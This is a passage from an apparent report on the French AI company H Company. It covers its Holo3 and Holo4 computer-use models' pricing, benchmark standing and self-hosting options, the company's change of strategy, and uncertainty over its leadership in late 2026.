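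The cost claims rest on a design called a mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each word fragment it processes. The larger Holo3 uses 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters at a time, and the smaller uses 3 billion of its 35 billion. H charged about $3 per million output tokens for the larger model and $1.80 for the smaller, which scored about four tasks lower. In a post reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Holo Company launches Holo3, SOTA Computer Use model* (2026), H said Holo3 cost a tenth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. gentic.news lists Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $15 per million output tokens, five times the price of the larger Holo3. However, a model with a lower price per token loses some of that advantage if it needs more steps or attempts to finish a task.

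In March 2026, H called Holo3's score a new state of the art. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 two months later, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since. Holo4's 85.2% is a clear advance on Holo3, but the score alone does not show where H now ranks. H's more durable advantage may be that customers can run its models themselves. *Holo3.1*, a June 2026 update, added versions small enough for a customer's own machines, and H has published the weights of both Holo4 models. A bank that will not send pictures of its screens to an outside company could use these models.

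H Company says Holo4 can also write and run code or call other software directly, as well as operating a screen, often within the same task. Where a direct connection exists, using it is faster than clicking through a program.

Little of this resembles the multi-agent plan of 2024, in which specialised agents would learn from one another. H now promotes one general model for "screens, code, and tools". Its develop­ers' documentation includes a feature called Subagents, in which a manager agent divides a task among several others that work in parallel, but these agents need not learn from each other. The surviving part of the plan is training agents by trial and error in artificial environments. The change of direction began before Cloix took over, since H had already built Holo1 on Qwen and released it under Kantor.

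### Who runs H in late 2026

Cloix was still head of the company on 7 December 2026, when Boero (2026) interviewed him for the French technology site Clubic. The interview, *Le Français H Company laisse son IA prendre la main sur l'écran*, covered how H protects customers' data and when a person keeps the final decision.

Sifre's position is less certain. In January 2026, Welcome to the Jungle's *H Company* still introduced him as co-founder and chief technology officer. In November, H Company's *Meet our teams* named only Cloix under "Leadership" and no longer mentioned Sifre, the last of the DeepMind researchers on whose reputation the company had raised its seed money. This is weak evidence that he had left, because the page also omitted every other executive, including whoever ran finance or research, and there seems to have been no press report of a departure.

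The rest of the top team is hard to identify. In March 2026, H advertised for a head of engineering and a chief information security officer, as well as the global marketing chief. There was some continuity in research below Sifre, as the January recruitment profile also describes a research team lead called Pierre-Louis, who had worked at DeepMind and joined H as a founding member of the research staff.

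Kantor does not appear to have announced another company. His undated biography on Stanford University's website, which was online in May 2026, describes him as an entrepreneur, investor and "futurist", and refers to his leadership of H in the past tense. It lists his current interests as agentic systems and "AGI infrastructure", which seems similar to the project that H's board reportedly turned down.
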